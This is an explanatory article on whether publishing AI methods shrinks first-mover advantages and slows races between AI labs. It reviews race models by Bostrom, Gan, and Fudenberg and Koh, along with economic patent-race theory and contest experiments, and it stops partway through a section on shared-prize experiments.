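# First-mover advantage and winner-take-all stakes when AI research is open

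## The argument that open methods shrink the prize for being first

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often compete to reach new capabilities first. Method openness is the practice of publishing the algorithms, code and training recipe behind an AI system. Its supporters cite several benefits, including faster science and outside scrutiny. They also argue that if rivals can soon use whatever the leader discovers, being first is worth less, so companies and governments have less reason to hurry or to skimp on safety work. Critics reply that the winner's gains come mostly from computing power, customers and usage data, which rivals can't get from a published paper.

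### Prizes and races

In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe treats large gains from relative advantage as the defining feature of a technology race. These are gains from being ahead of others, beyond those from having the technology itself. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a "winner takes more" race, in which each company values second place less than first and third place less than second. Winner-take-all is the extreme case, in which the first to arrive gets nearly everything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the empirical claim that AI development increasingly resembles this extreme.

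The prize gap is the difference between what an actor gets if it wins and what it gets if a rival wins. The incentive to race depends on this gap, not on the size of the winnings. A company that would earn ten billion dollars whoever came first has no financial reason to beat its rivals. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built this idea into an early model of AI races, which the EA Forum's *AI race* entry summarizes. In the model, a team gets 1 if it wins, 0 if the race ends in disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins. The prize gap is therefore *e*, which they call enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster if *e* is 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from the same model to study a promise by firms to share extreme profits, which could narrow the gap even if every method stayed secret.

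A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain from arriving earlier. A company has one if, for example, switching is so much trouble that its customers stay even after a rival matches its product. A lead that rests only on having a better product does not count, because it ends as soon as a rival's product overtakes it.

Race intensity is how much an actor spends and how fast it moves out of concern that a rival might get there first, so a company that spends heavily on data centers to serve paying customers is not necessarily racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats racing as a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage. Spending and caution can change independently, so a fall in one is weak evidence about the other.

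### What can be open

When Bostrom (2017) wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he knew of no academic work directly on the subject. He distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and treats each as a matter of degree. At the most open extreme, a lab could leave webcams and microphones running so that outsiders could follow its research meetings. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, divides the same material into technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines).

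Method openness covers the science and the code. With open weights, the developer releases a trained model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. A developer can do either without the other. A rival can use a downloaded model immediately, but published methods also give it the means to build the next one if it can pay for the training. Participants in the workshops behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) often judged open weights insufficient for meaningful access while data, computing power and other infrastructure stayed closed.

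Openness about capabilities shows rivals where they stand but, unlike openness about methods, does not help them catch up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states that compete over a dangerous military technology. As Emery-Xu summarizes the result, states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. A lab that announces a breakthrough and withholds the method may thus intensify a race without shrinking anybody's prize gap. Evidence about announcements is therefore of little use for judging the effects of publishing methods.

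### The chain of premises

Set out in full, the argument for method openness needs five premises.

1. Methods spread. Rivals can use what a developer publishes without paying for it. Economists call this benefit a spillover.
2. Rivals then match the leader sooner. They skip the trial and error that the leader went through, and the catch-up lag, the time between the leader's reaching a capability and a rival's matching it, gets shorter.
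3. Winning is then worth less over losing, since the winner has the capability to itself for a shorter time and the losers end up with more.
4. Actors with less at stake race less hard.
5. Actors expect all this in advance. They order chips and hire researchers long before the results arrive, so a publication that nobody foresaw comes too late to restrain them.

Each premise can be partly true, and different evidence bears on each. Whether methods spread depends on what developers leave out of their publications and whether outsiders can reconstruct it. Krakovna points out that researchers can struggle to reproduce a neural network's results from the paper alone, because the results depend heavily on how its settings are tuned and on differences between machines. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how weaker developers catch up with the frontier, assumes that every developer benefits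 from efficiency gains and calls this a simplification. Catch-up could slow substantially if a leading company keeps its data or algorithms secret, or makes advances that work only with its own models and hardware.

Researchers can measure how quickly a lab catches up by comparing the dates when it and the leading lab reached the same capability. A short lag fits the argument, but it is harder to show that publication caused it, because ideas also spread when staff and interns change jobs, as Bostrom notes, and rivals sometimes make the same discovery independently.

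Testing the premise about value requires evidence on who earned what after methods spread, in AI or in older industries where inventors had to disclose their work. For states, the test is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, one large enough to dominate rivals from then on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this as a key issue. If a six-month lead were enough, publication that cut the lag from two years to six months would not shrink the prize gap.

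Experiments can test whether people compete less when less is at stake, and spending records can show what labs did after their methods became public, but both kinds of evidence are hard to interpret. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, which suggests that an actor's position in the race matters as well as the prize. Another difficulty is that racing is likely to promote secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, so fiercely competitive labs would probably be secretive even if openness did nothing to reduce competition.

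The remaining relevant evidence is what executives and officials believe they would win by being first, and whether they think today's openness will last until it matters.

### A smaller prize, or one that speed cannot buy

Publication could calm a race by shrinking the prize, meaning the gap between what the winner and the loser earn, or by reducing how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning. Suppose the winner of a market earns 100 and the loser 20, a gap of 80, and a month's head start raises a company's chance of winning by five percentage points. The month is then worth 0.05 × 80 = 4. If openness lowers the winner's earnings to 80 and raises the loser's to 40, the gap falls to 40 and the month is worth 2. If openness instead leaves earnings unchanged but cuts the effect of a month's head start from five percentage points to one, the month is worth 0.8.

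Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an extreme version of the second possibility. Every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so all of them work from the same frontier. A lab that speeds up moves its rivals forward equally, and with three labs, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize whatever it does. The prize is as large as before, but the labs slow down because speed no longer improves their odds of winning it. The opposite extreme is winner-take-all in Gan's sense, where the first lab to arrive is nearly certain to win. In his illustrative numbers, AI falls between the two, and a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning.

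If openness works by shrinking the prize, leaders in open fields should earn little more than followers. If it works by cutting the link between speed and winning, leaders may still earn much more, but they should often not be the ones who came first.

Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of his ideal. A late release gives the publishing lab a head start for the length of the delay. Research that labs keep private gives them a reason to speed up again. Published findings reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Gan also gives every lab the same computing power and excludes customer revenue from the payoffs, so the main objection to the argument cannot arise in his model. That objection is that labs may race to build data centers if computing power decides who wins once methods are shared.

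### Bostrom's two claims

Bostrom gives both the best-known statement of the argument and a reason to fear the opposite result. His supporting claim depends on openness today making developers more likely to share more advanced AI later, which might happen if openness becomes a norm or leads to commitments they cannot easily back out of. Developers who expect a full share of AI's benefits, whoever builds it first, have less motive to put speed before safety and should find it easier to cooperate. Publishing papers now helps only to the extent that it makes later sharing believable, and Bostrom observes that a reversible policy cannot do this.

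Bostrom's other claim is that openness makes the race closer. Some of the gap between developers exists because one knows things another doesn't. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, the main remaining differences are in access to computing power and data, so more developers are close to the frontier. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system works. In a close race, a team that stops to do this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. So may a team whose safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A larger group of close competitors is also more likely to include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

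These claims are compatible. One concerns how much a developer loses if a rival wins, and the other how much a pause raises the chance of that happening. The expected loss from a pause is the product of the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader is well ahead, the prize gap is 80, and stopping for a month lowers the leader's chance of winning by one percentage point. The expected loss is 0.8. If openness halves the gap to 40 but brings rivals so close that the same pause lowers the chance by ten points, the expected loss rises fivefold, to 4. With rivals that close, the gap would have to fall below 8 before the expected loss was smaller than the original 0.8. Evidence of a smaller prize gap would therefore not be enough to show that openness reduces the loss from pausing.

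Askell, Brundage and Hadfield likewise argue that two separate factors make it harder for companies to cooperate on safety: a close race between the front-runners, and a large difference between the value of winning and the value of losing. Bostrom's examples make the effect of closeness on the danger seem more certain than it is. Dafoe, in the Future of Humanity Institute agenda, calls it plausible that races get more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but he asks whether this is robust and cites a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which racing is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

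Gan and Bostrom still appear to conflict, since Gan's labs slow down under full publication while Bostrom's developers lose the option of slowing down. The difference lies in the last step. Gan's labs share every finding immediately, including the final one, so nobody arrives first. In Bostrom's race, one developer still completes the decisive system before the others, even though all of them know the methods. Which outcome to expect therefore depends largely on whether labs would keep publishing without delay right up to the capability they are racing for. Assuming that openness makes the final stage of the race closer, Bostrom counts the lost ability to pause as an important drawback, though he calls his whole analysis tentative.

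### The objection in its three forms

Bostrom's supporting claim requires full sharing in the benefits of AI, which takes much more than access to methods. He acknowledges this when he mentions a future in which some components of advanced AI are free while others, such as computing power, remain proprietary. He also explains how a firm can profit from an idea that it gives away. Copying takes time and effort, so the originator has the idea to itself for a while. The originator may also own a complementary asset, something other than the idea that is needed to make money from it. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Its competitors may copy the technique freely, but the company still profits because it owns the deposits. The objection to the argument is that the leading AI developers also own complementary assets, such as computing power.

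Even when methods are open, a developer can keep an advantage through computing power. Training and running advanced models takes large numbers of specialized chips, and a developer with more of them can apply a published method on a scale that its rivals cannot afford. In 2017, Bostrom thought one company or small group was less likely to gain a large advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power than by making a critical algorithmic breakthrough.

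The second form of the objection is that companies benefit from deploying a product early, even when rivals can copy the method. The first-mover advantages that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list include reputation, the capture of resources such as data, hardware and talent, and switching costs, meaning the expense and trouble a customer faces in moving to another supplier. A rival that copies the method a few months later may offer an equally good product and still find that customers have already committed to the first company.

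The third form concerns data. Dafoe, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, describes a "virtuous cycle", often called a data flywheel, in which better AI attracts customers, whose data make the AI better. A strong flywheel would weaken the argument more than switching costs do. Switching costs protect the leader's revenue but still let rivals match its quality. With a strong flywheel, the leader could pull ahead in quality again after its methods became public, so the catch-up lag would stop shrinking.

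## What race models say about prizes and shared methods

In most economic models of invention races, competitors try less hard when the advantage of winning over losing is smaller, as supporters of openness expect. Publishing a method reduces that advantage, but it also makes research cheaper for rivals and brings them closer to the leader. In many of the same models, those changes make everyone try harder.

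### A contest between two developers

A small example shows how far the prize may have to fall before publication slows anyone down. It uses a standard formula for contests, but its numbers are invented and it is not a published model of AI. Two developers choose their research effort, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so developer 1 wins with probability *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂). A unit of effort costs developer 1 *c*₁ and developer 2 *c*₂. The prize gap is *G*.

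Effort can win a developer only the gap, so developer 1 adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly what the unit costs:

G·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁

Developer 2 faces the same choice, which gives G·x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂. Adding the two conditions and simplifying gives

total effort = x₁ + x₂ = G/(c₁ + c₂)

Substituting this total back into the conditions gives an effort of G·c₂/(c₁ + c₂)² for developer 1 and G·c₁/(c₁ + c₂)² for developer 2. After multiplying by unit costs, the two developers turn out to spend the same amount, and together they spend

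total spending = 2·G·c₁·c₂/(c₁ + c₂)²

Effort and spending are both proportional to the prize gap, *G*, so if publication halved the gap and changed nothing else, both would halve. Effort also rises whenever research gets cheaper for either developer. Spending also depends on the ratio of the two developers' research costs, and it reaches its maximum, half the prize gap, when those costs are equal.

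Suppose the leader's unit cost is 1 and the laggard's is 4, because the laggard has to work out much of what the leader already knows. The prize gap is 90. Total effort is 90/(1 + 4) = 18. The leader supplies 14.4 of this, so it wins 80 percent of the time. Each developer spends 14.4, for a total of 28.8. The leader then publishes its methods, and the laggard's unit cost falls to 1.

| | Laggard's unit cost | Prize gap | Total effort | Total spending |
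|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods secret | 4 | 90 | 18 | 28.8 |
| Methods published, same gap | 1 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Methods published, smaller gap | 1 | 57.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Methods published, much smaller gap | 1 | 36 | 18 | 18 |

If the gap stays at 90, publication raises both effort and spending to 45. Spending falls below its old level only if publication cuts the gap by more than 36 percent, to below 57.6. Effort falls below its old level only if the gap shrinks by more than 60 percent, to below 36. Between those two values, developers spend less than before but do more research, so anyone who looked only at their budgets would wrongly conclude that development had slowed.

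The example favors the critics because it starts with a large cost difference that publication removes completely. If chips made up most of the laggard's cost and publication lowered it only from 4 to 3, spending would fall once the prize gap dropped below 76.8, and effort would fall once it dropped below 72. A laggard that is short of chips gains less from a published method, so publication intensifies the contest less. For the same reason, it probably shrinks the winner's prize less.

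Publication may also bring in developers that could not compete before. If *n* developers have the same unit cost, each spends G(n − 1)/n². When the gap G is 90, two developers spend 22.5 each (45 in total), three spend 20 each (60 in total), and five spend 14.4 each (72 in total). Each newcomer lowers what the others spend but raises the total, so the race can intensify overall even as individual labs' budgets shrink.

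### Patent races and the effect of catching up

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, found the same pattern in a model that includes time. Identical firms each invest in research at the start, and the more a firm invests, the higher its chance of making the discovery in any given month. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. As more firms join, each invests less, but the first discovery comes sooner. For example, if two firms each had a 20 percent yearly rate of discovery, the expected wait would be 1/0.4 = 2.5 years. With four firms at 15 percent each, it would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7 years.

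Loury's firms also invest more than would maximize their combined profits, since each ignores the winnings its investment takes from the others. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research raises innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. But they found that competition in the existing product market lowers innovation compared with monopoly. An open method could increase both kinds of competition by helping more firms do research and sell similar products. The models therefore don't settle which effect is larger for AI.

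A bigger limitation is that publication can have little effect in Loury's model. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), point out that past research in such models has no effect on a firm's current chance of discovery. No firm can pull ahead, so there is no lead for publication to erase. In their own models, firms accumulate experience, and a tiny head start can be enough to end a race if the follower has no way to overtake and the prize is too small to support two firms. Both firms would lose money if both stayed in, but the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing was profitable. The follower foresees this and drops out at once.

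When a follower can overtake the leader, the outcome is less extreme. Firms compete hard while they are nearly even, and the others give up if one gets far enough ahead. A leader that publishes its methods could therefore revive a race that would have ended if it had kept them secret.

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, come closest to showing what sharing an intermediate result does. Two firms compete for a prize *W* that requires two stages of research, and each knows how far the other has got. A firm's effort depends on how much completing its current stage would raise its expected payoff. Grossman and Shapiro prove that a leader works harder than a follower, and that both speed up if the follower draws level, because the leader then has more to lose and the follower has more to gain. When both are in the final stage, each expects to earn less than *W*/2, so finishing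 first would raise either firm's payoff by more than *W*/2. Each firm also responds to the other's extra effort by further increasing its own.

If the leader published its first-stage result, both firms would immediately be in the final stage. The final prize would be as large as before, and both would work harder for it. Without publication, the follower might have quit. Grossman and Shapiro's simulations show that quitting is most likely when fixed costs are high or the prize is small. This supports Bostrom's worry that openness makes races closer.

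But the comparison changes if the firms know from the start that whoever completes the first stage will share the result. Neither firm then gains a lead by completing it, and each benefits as much from its rival's success as from its own. Under Grossman and Shapiro's conditions, each firm would put less effort into the first stage than under secrecy. Openness would slow that stage and speed up the one that follows. It might have this effect in AI if labs share basic research but keep the last steps toward a product to themselves.

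### Less research without less progress

Patent-race models usually assume that the winner takes the whole prize. Other models leave out the race and describe how firms behave when part of each firm's research leaks to its rivals. Gilbert, in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm earns if it invests in research and what it earns if it doesn't. Such spillovers reduce this difference partly by raising what a firm earns if it does no research.

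d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked this out for two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first chooses an amount of research *x*, which lowers its own production cost per unit by *x* and its rival's by β*x*. The number β measures the spillover. It is 0 if the rival learns nothing and 1 if the rival benefits as much as the firm that did the work. The firms then choose how much to produce. When they act independently, each does this much research:

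x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Here *a* and *b* describe demand, *A* is the production cost before any research, and γ sets how expensive research is. As the spillover β rises from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), the term (2 − β) in the numerator falls from 2 to 1. The product (2 − β)(1 + β) in the denominator is 2 at both values, so complete spillover halves each firm's research. But each firm also benefits fully from the other's research, so its production cost falls by as much as it would without spillover, and total output is the same.

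The table below uses invented values: a − A = 7, b = 1 and γ = 2. Research spending per firm is γx²/2.

| Spillover (β) | Research per firm | Spending per firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.42 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

Spending falls by three-quarters from the first row to the last, but progress is no slower. Progress is fastest in the middle row, where each firm still has a fairly strong reason to do research and can also use half of what its rival learns. A drop in research budgets after methods became public would therefore be weak evidence that AI capabilities were advancing more slowly.

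The model also separates the competitive motive for research from other motives. When β is below one-half, a firm's research makes its rival produce less, so part of the benefit comes at the rival's expense. When β is above one-half, the research makes the rival produce more. Spillovers therefore weaken the competitive motive, much as supporters of openness claim. They also encourage each firm to leave the work to the other, which has nothing to do with a race. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's analysis, independent firms always do less research than would be best for society, so reducing it further usually makes society worse off. They do not model accidents, which are the main reason to want AI research to slow down.

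How much leaks out also depends on the kind of work. In an erratum to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that general, early-stage research leaks more than applied development. (The erratum corrects their ranking of outcomes for small spillovers but leaves the formula above unchanged.) A paper on a new training algorithm is closer to early-stage research. The engineering that makes a particular model cheap to run on a particular company's chips is closer to applied development, and rivals might learn much less of it even from a company that publishes freely.

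### Gan's race between AI labs

Gan models the contest for a prize and the danger of an accident together. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's future earnings.

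If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. Gan models this as a logit contest, in which the odds between any two labs depend only on how far apart they finish. If *T* is a lab's finishing date in months, its chance of winning is e^(−κT) divided by the sum of the same expression for all labs. κ measures how much a head start matters. When κ is zero, every lab has the same chance. At Gan's main value of 0.075, a lab that finishes a year before a rival has about 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning. All labs also keep some business whether they win or lose. Gan sets π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, at one-half.

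A lab that finishes later has had more time to learn how to make its systems safe. Gan calls the resulting reduction in danger the value of a month. If it is 1 percent, another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by 0.01. To decide how fast to go, a lab compares this benefit with what it would lose by waiting:

1. With *N* labs of equal size, each lab's research creates one *N*th of the industry's danger. A month of delay by one lab therefore reduces the total danger by one *N*th of the value of a month.
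2. The delay costs the lab *r*, the monthly rate at which it discounts later earnings. It also worsens the lab's odds of winning, which costs another κ(N − 1)π/N.
3. The lab slows down until the benefit and the cost are equal. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the value a month must reach before a racing lab will accept the delay: Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls this the racing hurdle. With three labs and a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25, which he rounds to 8.3 percent a month. If speed had no effect on who won, only the first term, *Nr*, would remain, and the hurdle would be 0.75 percent. A rule that set the same pace for all three labs would lower it to 0.25 percent. The labs would then weigh the whole danger against the cost of waiting, and no lab would fall behind by slowing down.

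| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power in capability research | Length of race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, head start half as decisive | 4.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs, head start irrelevant | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
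| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The second row is probably the most relevant to real openness, which might reduce the value of a head start without eliminating it. Halving κ means that a lab with a one-year lead has about 1.6 times its rival's chance of winning, instead of 2.5 times. The labs then cut their research share from 50 to 8 percent, and the race takes almost a year longer.

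Shrinking the prize can lower the hurdle as much as halving κ does, because the hurdle depends on κ multiplied by π. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth three times the business that each lab keeps whether or not it wins. π would fall from one-half to one-quarter if the prize lost two-thirds of its value and that value disappeared, or if the prize lost half its value and that half went to all three labs equally. Either change would lower the hurdle to 4.5 percent.

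Adding labs has the opposite effect. A fourth lab raises the hurdle to 10.6 percent and research to the maximum the model allows. Part of this increase comes from Gan's assumption that an extra lab adds no danger if all labs keep the same pace, so each lab is responsible for a smaller share of the total. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the hurdle falls slightly, to about 8.0 percent with four labs. Each lab may then do a little less research, but the total danger still rises in all the cases Gan calculates. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) also found in *Racing to the precipice* that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. An open method that slows three incumbents could therefore still speed up the race if it brought in enough serious competitors.

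In Gan's Proposition 3, every lab publishes its findings immediately, so speed no longer improves a lab's odds of winning and the contest part of the hurdle disappears. Publication also removes the other reason to hurry. Under secrecy, a lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier finish but is responsible for only a third of the danger. When three labs share a frontier, one lab's extra research brings the common finish forward by only a third as much as it would if all three sped up, so its benefit is also cut to a third. Each lab therefore stops at the same hurdle as under the common rule, 0.25 percent a month, and average research falls to 0.06 percent of computing power.

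### What the slowdown depends on

The numbers in Gan's working paper describe a scenario. He assumes that racing labs devote half of their computing power to capability research, then picks the value of κ, which measures how strongly AI customers reward a head start, that makes them do so. He does not estimate κ. Discounting and each lab's partial responsibility for the danger account for 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent hurdle, and he attributes the rest to the contest. The result that the contest causes most of the race therefore follows largely from the assumptions. A research share of 0.06 percent is also hard to take literally. For both reasons, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

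Publication takes time, and on Gan's timeline even a short delay could matter. At racing speed, the labs cover the second half of the distance to superhuman science in the last three months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in that half. If labs published three months late, their rivals would see none of the findings from that half before the race ended. Slower labs would spend longer on the second half, so the same delay would keep fewer of those findings from rivals. By Gan's formula, a lab that finished three months before two tied rivals would win 39 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three tied.

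Gan leaves out customer revenue and foreign rivals. Revenue could slow research if labs used their chips to serve customers instead, or speed it up if better models sold for more. Foreign rivals could include a government that feared losing a military contest, which might respond to shared findings very differently from a company worried about sales.

Gan's model gives every lab an equal chance at the prize, so it excludes the possibility behind the main objection to openness, that the lab with the most computing power may win once methods are shared. Part of his result would hold even if computing power did affect the chances. Suppose three labs had 60, 30 and 10 percent of the industry's computing power, and their chances of winning matched those shares. As long as the shares were fixed, a lab could not improve its chances by doing more capability research, because its findings would go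 to everyone. The equation for the research hurdle would be the same, and all three labs would still want the slow common pace.

The labs would also want more chips, but Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, so the labs in his model can't compete by buying them. If they could, and the simple contest at the start of this section applied, three equally efficient labs competing for a prize of 90 would spend a total of 60 on data centers, and publishing their research wouldn't reduce that. They might even spend more than they did under secrecy, when they competed partly on ideas. In that case, openness would have slowed research without making the labs spend less to beat each other. A lab that later stopped publishing would also have far more computing power to restart the race with.

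### When the danger is too small to slow anyone

In Gan's model, research costs labs nothing, so only the fear of catastrophe slows them down. Without that fear, even labs that published everything would go as fast as they could, because they would all prefer to earn their profits sooner. Gan takes his baseline 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, but he expects his figure to be higher because it applies only to a world in which labs race at full speed throughout.

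At 10 percent, a month is worth 0.63 percent to labs that put half their computing power into research. That is below the 0.75 percent hurdle that applies when speed has no effect on who wins, so removing the contest would not be enough to bring research below half. Full publication would still bring it below half, because it lowers the hurdle to 0.25 percent, but the slowdown would then depend on labs having to share the benefits of their own speed.

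Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study danger more directly. Two firms choose how fast to develop, and each can change speed at any time in response to the other. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's, so they grow at rate α − β when both advance together.

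They compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which the firms advance no faster than safety knowledge. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single disaster rate that summarizes how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

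For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. The firms race at a hazard of 0.3, but at 0.7 they may or may not race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

At low hazard the firms race because racing together is more profitable than pacing together. Neither would want to slow down even if it were sure the other would too. Openness is supposed to slow firms that go fast because of rivalry, so it would not help here. If the firms shared every advance and always stayed level, their profits would still grow at rate α − β, and both would still prefer to race.

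The middle range is closer to the usual picture of an AI race. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.3448 for each unit of its current profits if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep the leader racing.

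Their formula also complicates the argument that a smaller prize gap calms races. A smaller gap could lead to more caution if the winner earns less, or to less caution if the loser earns more. Suppose openness made a rival's progress less harmful, so that β fell from 1 to 0.5, with α and *g* unchanged and the same disaster risk at any distance beyond the safe level. A firm would lose less by being behind, but joint progress would become more profitable, and the lower dividing line would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. At a hazard of 0.7, pacing would no longer be possible. If openness instead lowered everyone's profits from progress, so that α fell, the lower line would fall too and pacing would become easier to sustain.

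Publishing a method also shows rivals how far the publisher has got. In a model where teams choose their level of safety once, Armstrong and his coauthors found that such information raises the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react to each other, and seeing each other's progress helps them. If each firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, a long enough delay can make pacing impossible in the middle range, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. If safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races secretly for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Firms could get the benefit of visibility without publishing their methods if an outside evaluator revealed their progress.

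Seeing what a rival does does not always make a race safer, even when firms can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they never go past a certain level of danger. If they see it only after a long delay, both may continue until disaster strikes. But when each firm also doubts whether its rival will ever stop, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither wants to stop first.

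## Experiments on shared prizes and disclosed work

Race models assume that competitors work out what they stand to gain and choose their effort accordingly. Experimenters have tested this by changing the prize or the disclosure rules and measuring how hard people compete.

### A programming contest with open code

The closest test of method openness comes from a programming contest. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a platform that runs such contests. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write an algorithm that identifies the gene segments making up a genetic sequence. Entrants had two weeks, and an automated system scored each submission for accuracy and speed. Boudreau and Lakhani randomly assigned the volunteers to three groups of about equal skill.

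In one group, participants could see everyone's scores but not each other's code until the contest ended. In another, everyone in the group could see all code as soon as its author submitted it. Both groups competed for $1,000 a week. In the secret group, the five best entries shared all the money, with $500 for first place. In the open group, the five best entries shared half, with $250 for first place, and the other half went to people whose earlier code the winners credited.

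| | Code secret until the end | Code open throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Members assigned | 245 | 244 |
| Members who submitted code | 46 (19%) | 33 (14%) |
| Hours worked per entrant (self-reported) | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Submissions | 319 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 19 |
| Best score (100-point scale) | 71 | 100 |
| 90th-percentile score | 47 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 11 |

Fewer people entered the open contest, and those who did worked less. Only 60 percent of entrants reported their hours. If the others worked about as long, the open group put in roughly 330 hours and the secret group 650, so the open group produced a much better algorithm with about half the work. This is similar to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's result that firms can do less research without slowing progress when each benefits from the other's findings. It is also some evidence against the hope that openness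 will slow AI down, because people in the open contest competed less hard and the technology improved faster.

The top scores were also closer together in the open contest, as Bostrom would expect. The 90th-percentile score was 94 percent of the best score in the open group and 66 percent in the secret group. The median entrant did no better with open code, even though 30 of the 33 entrants opened other people's submissions and looked at 34 each on average.

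Entrants in the open group also converged on a few promising approaches. That worked well for this problem, but Boudreau and Lakhani warn that it could trap a field in an inferior approach when the best one is less obvious. They do not expect open disclosure to produce better results in general.

The experiment's main weakness as a test of openness is that the prize and the disclosure rule changed together. First place paid half as much in the open group, and the difference between first and second prize fell from $250 to $125. Entrants may have worked less because there was less to win, because rivals could copy their work, or because they could copy others instead of working. Publishing an AI method might have all three effects, but nobody knows whether it would halve the prize.

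The experiment also tested each rule on only one group. Since members of the open group built on one another's code, a single good early submission could have shaped the whole result. The third group's code stayed secret for the first week and became open in the second. Its results somewhat reduce this concern because they fell between those of the other two groups, with 43 entrants, 236 submissions and a best score of 83.

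The effect on hours is more convincing than the effects on entry or submissions. Boudreau and Lakhani call the difference in entry significant, but in a simple comparison of 46 out of 245 with 33 out of 244, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The drop in submissions may overstate the fall in effort, because entrants could hold back code to keep rivals from seeing it.

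### Contests with shared prizes

Laboratory contests can vary how a prize is divided without letting anyone copy another contestant's work. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, paid students at Purdue University to add up sets of five two-digit numbers for five minutes. Sixty-nine students each chose six times between earning 40 cents per correct answer and entering a contest for $20 against the recorded scores of three earlier participants. The highest scorer won the whole $20 in three of the contests, and contestants split it in proportion to their correct answers in the other three.

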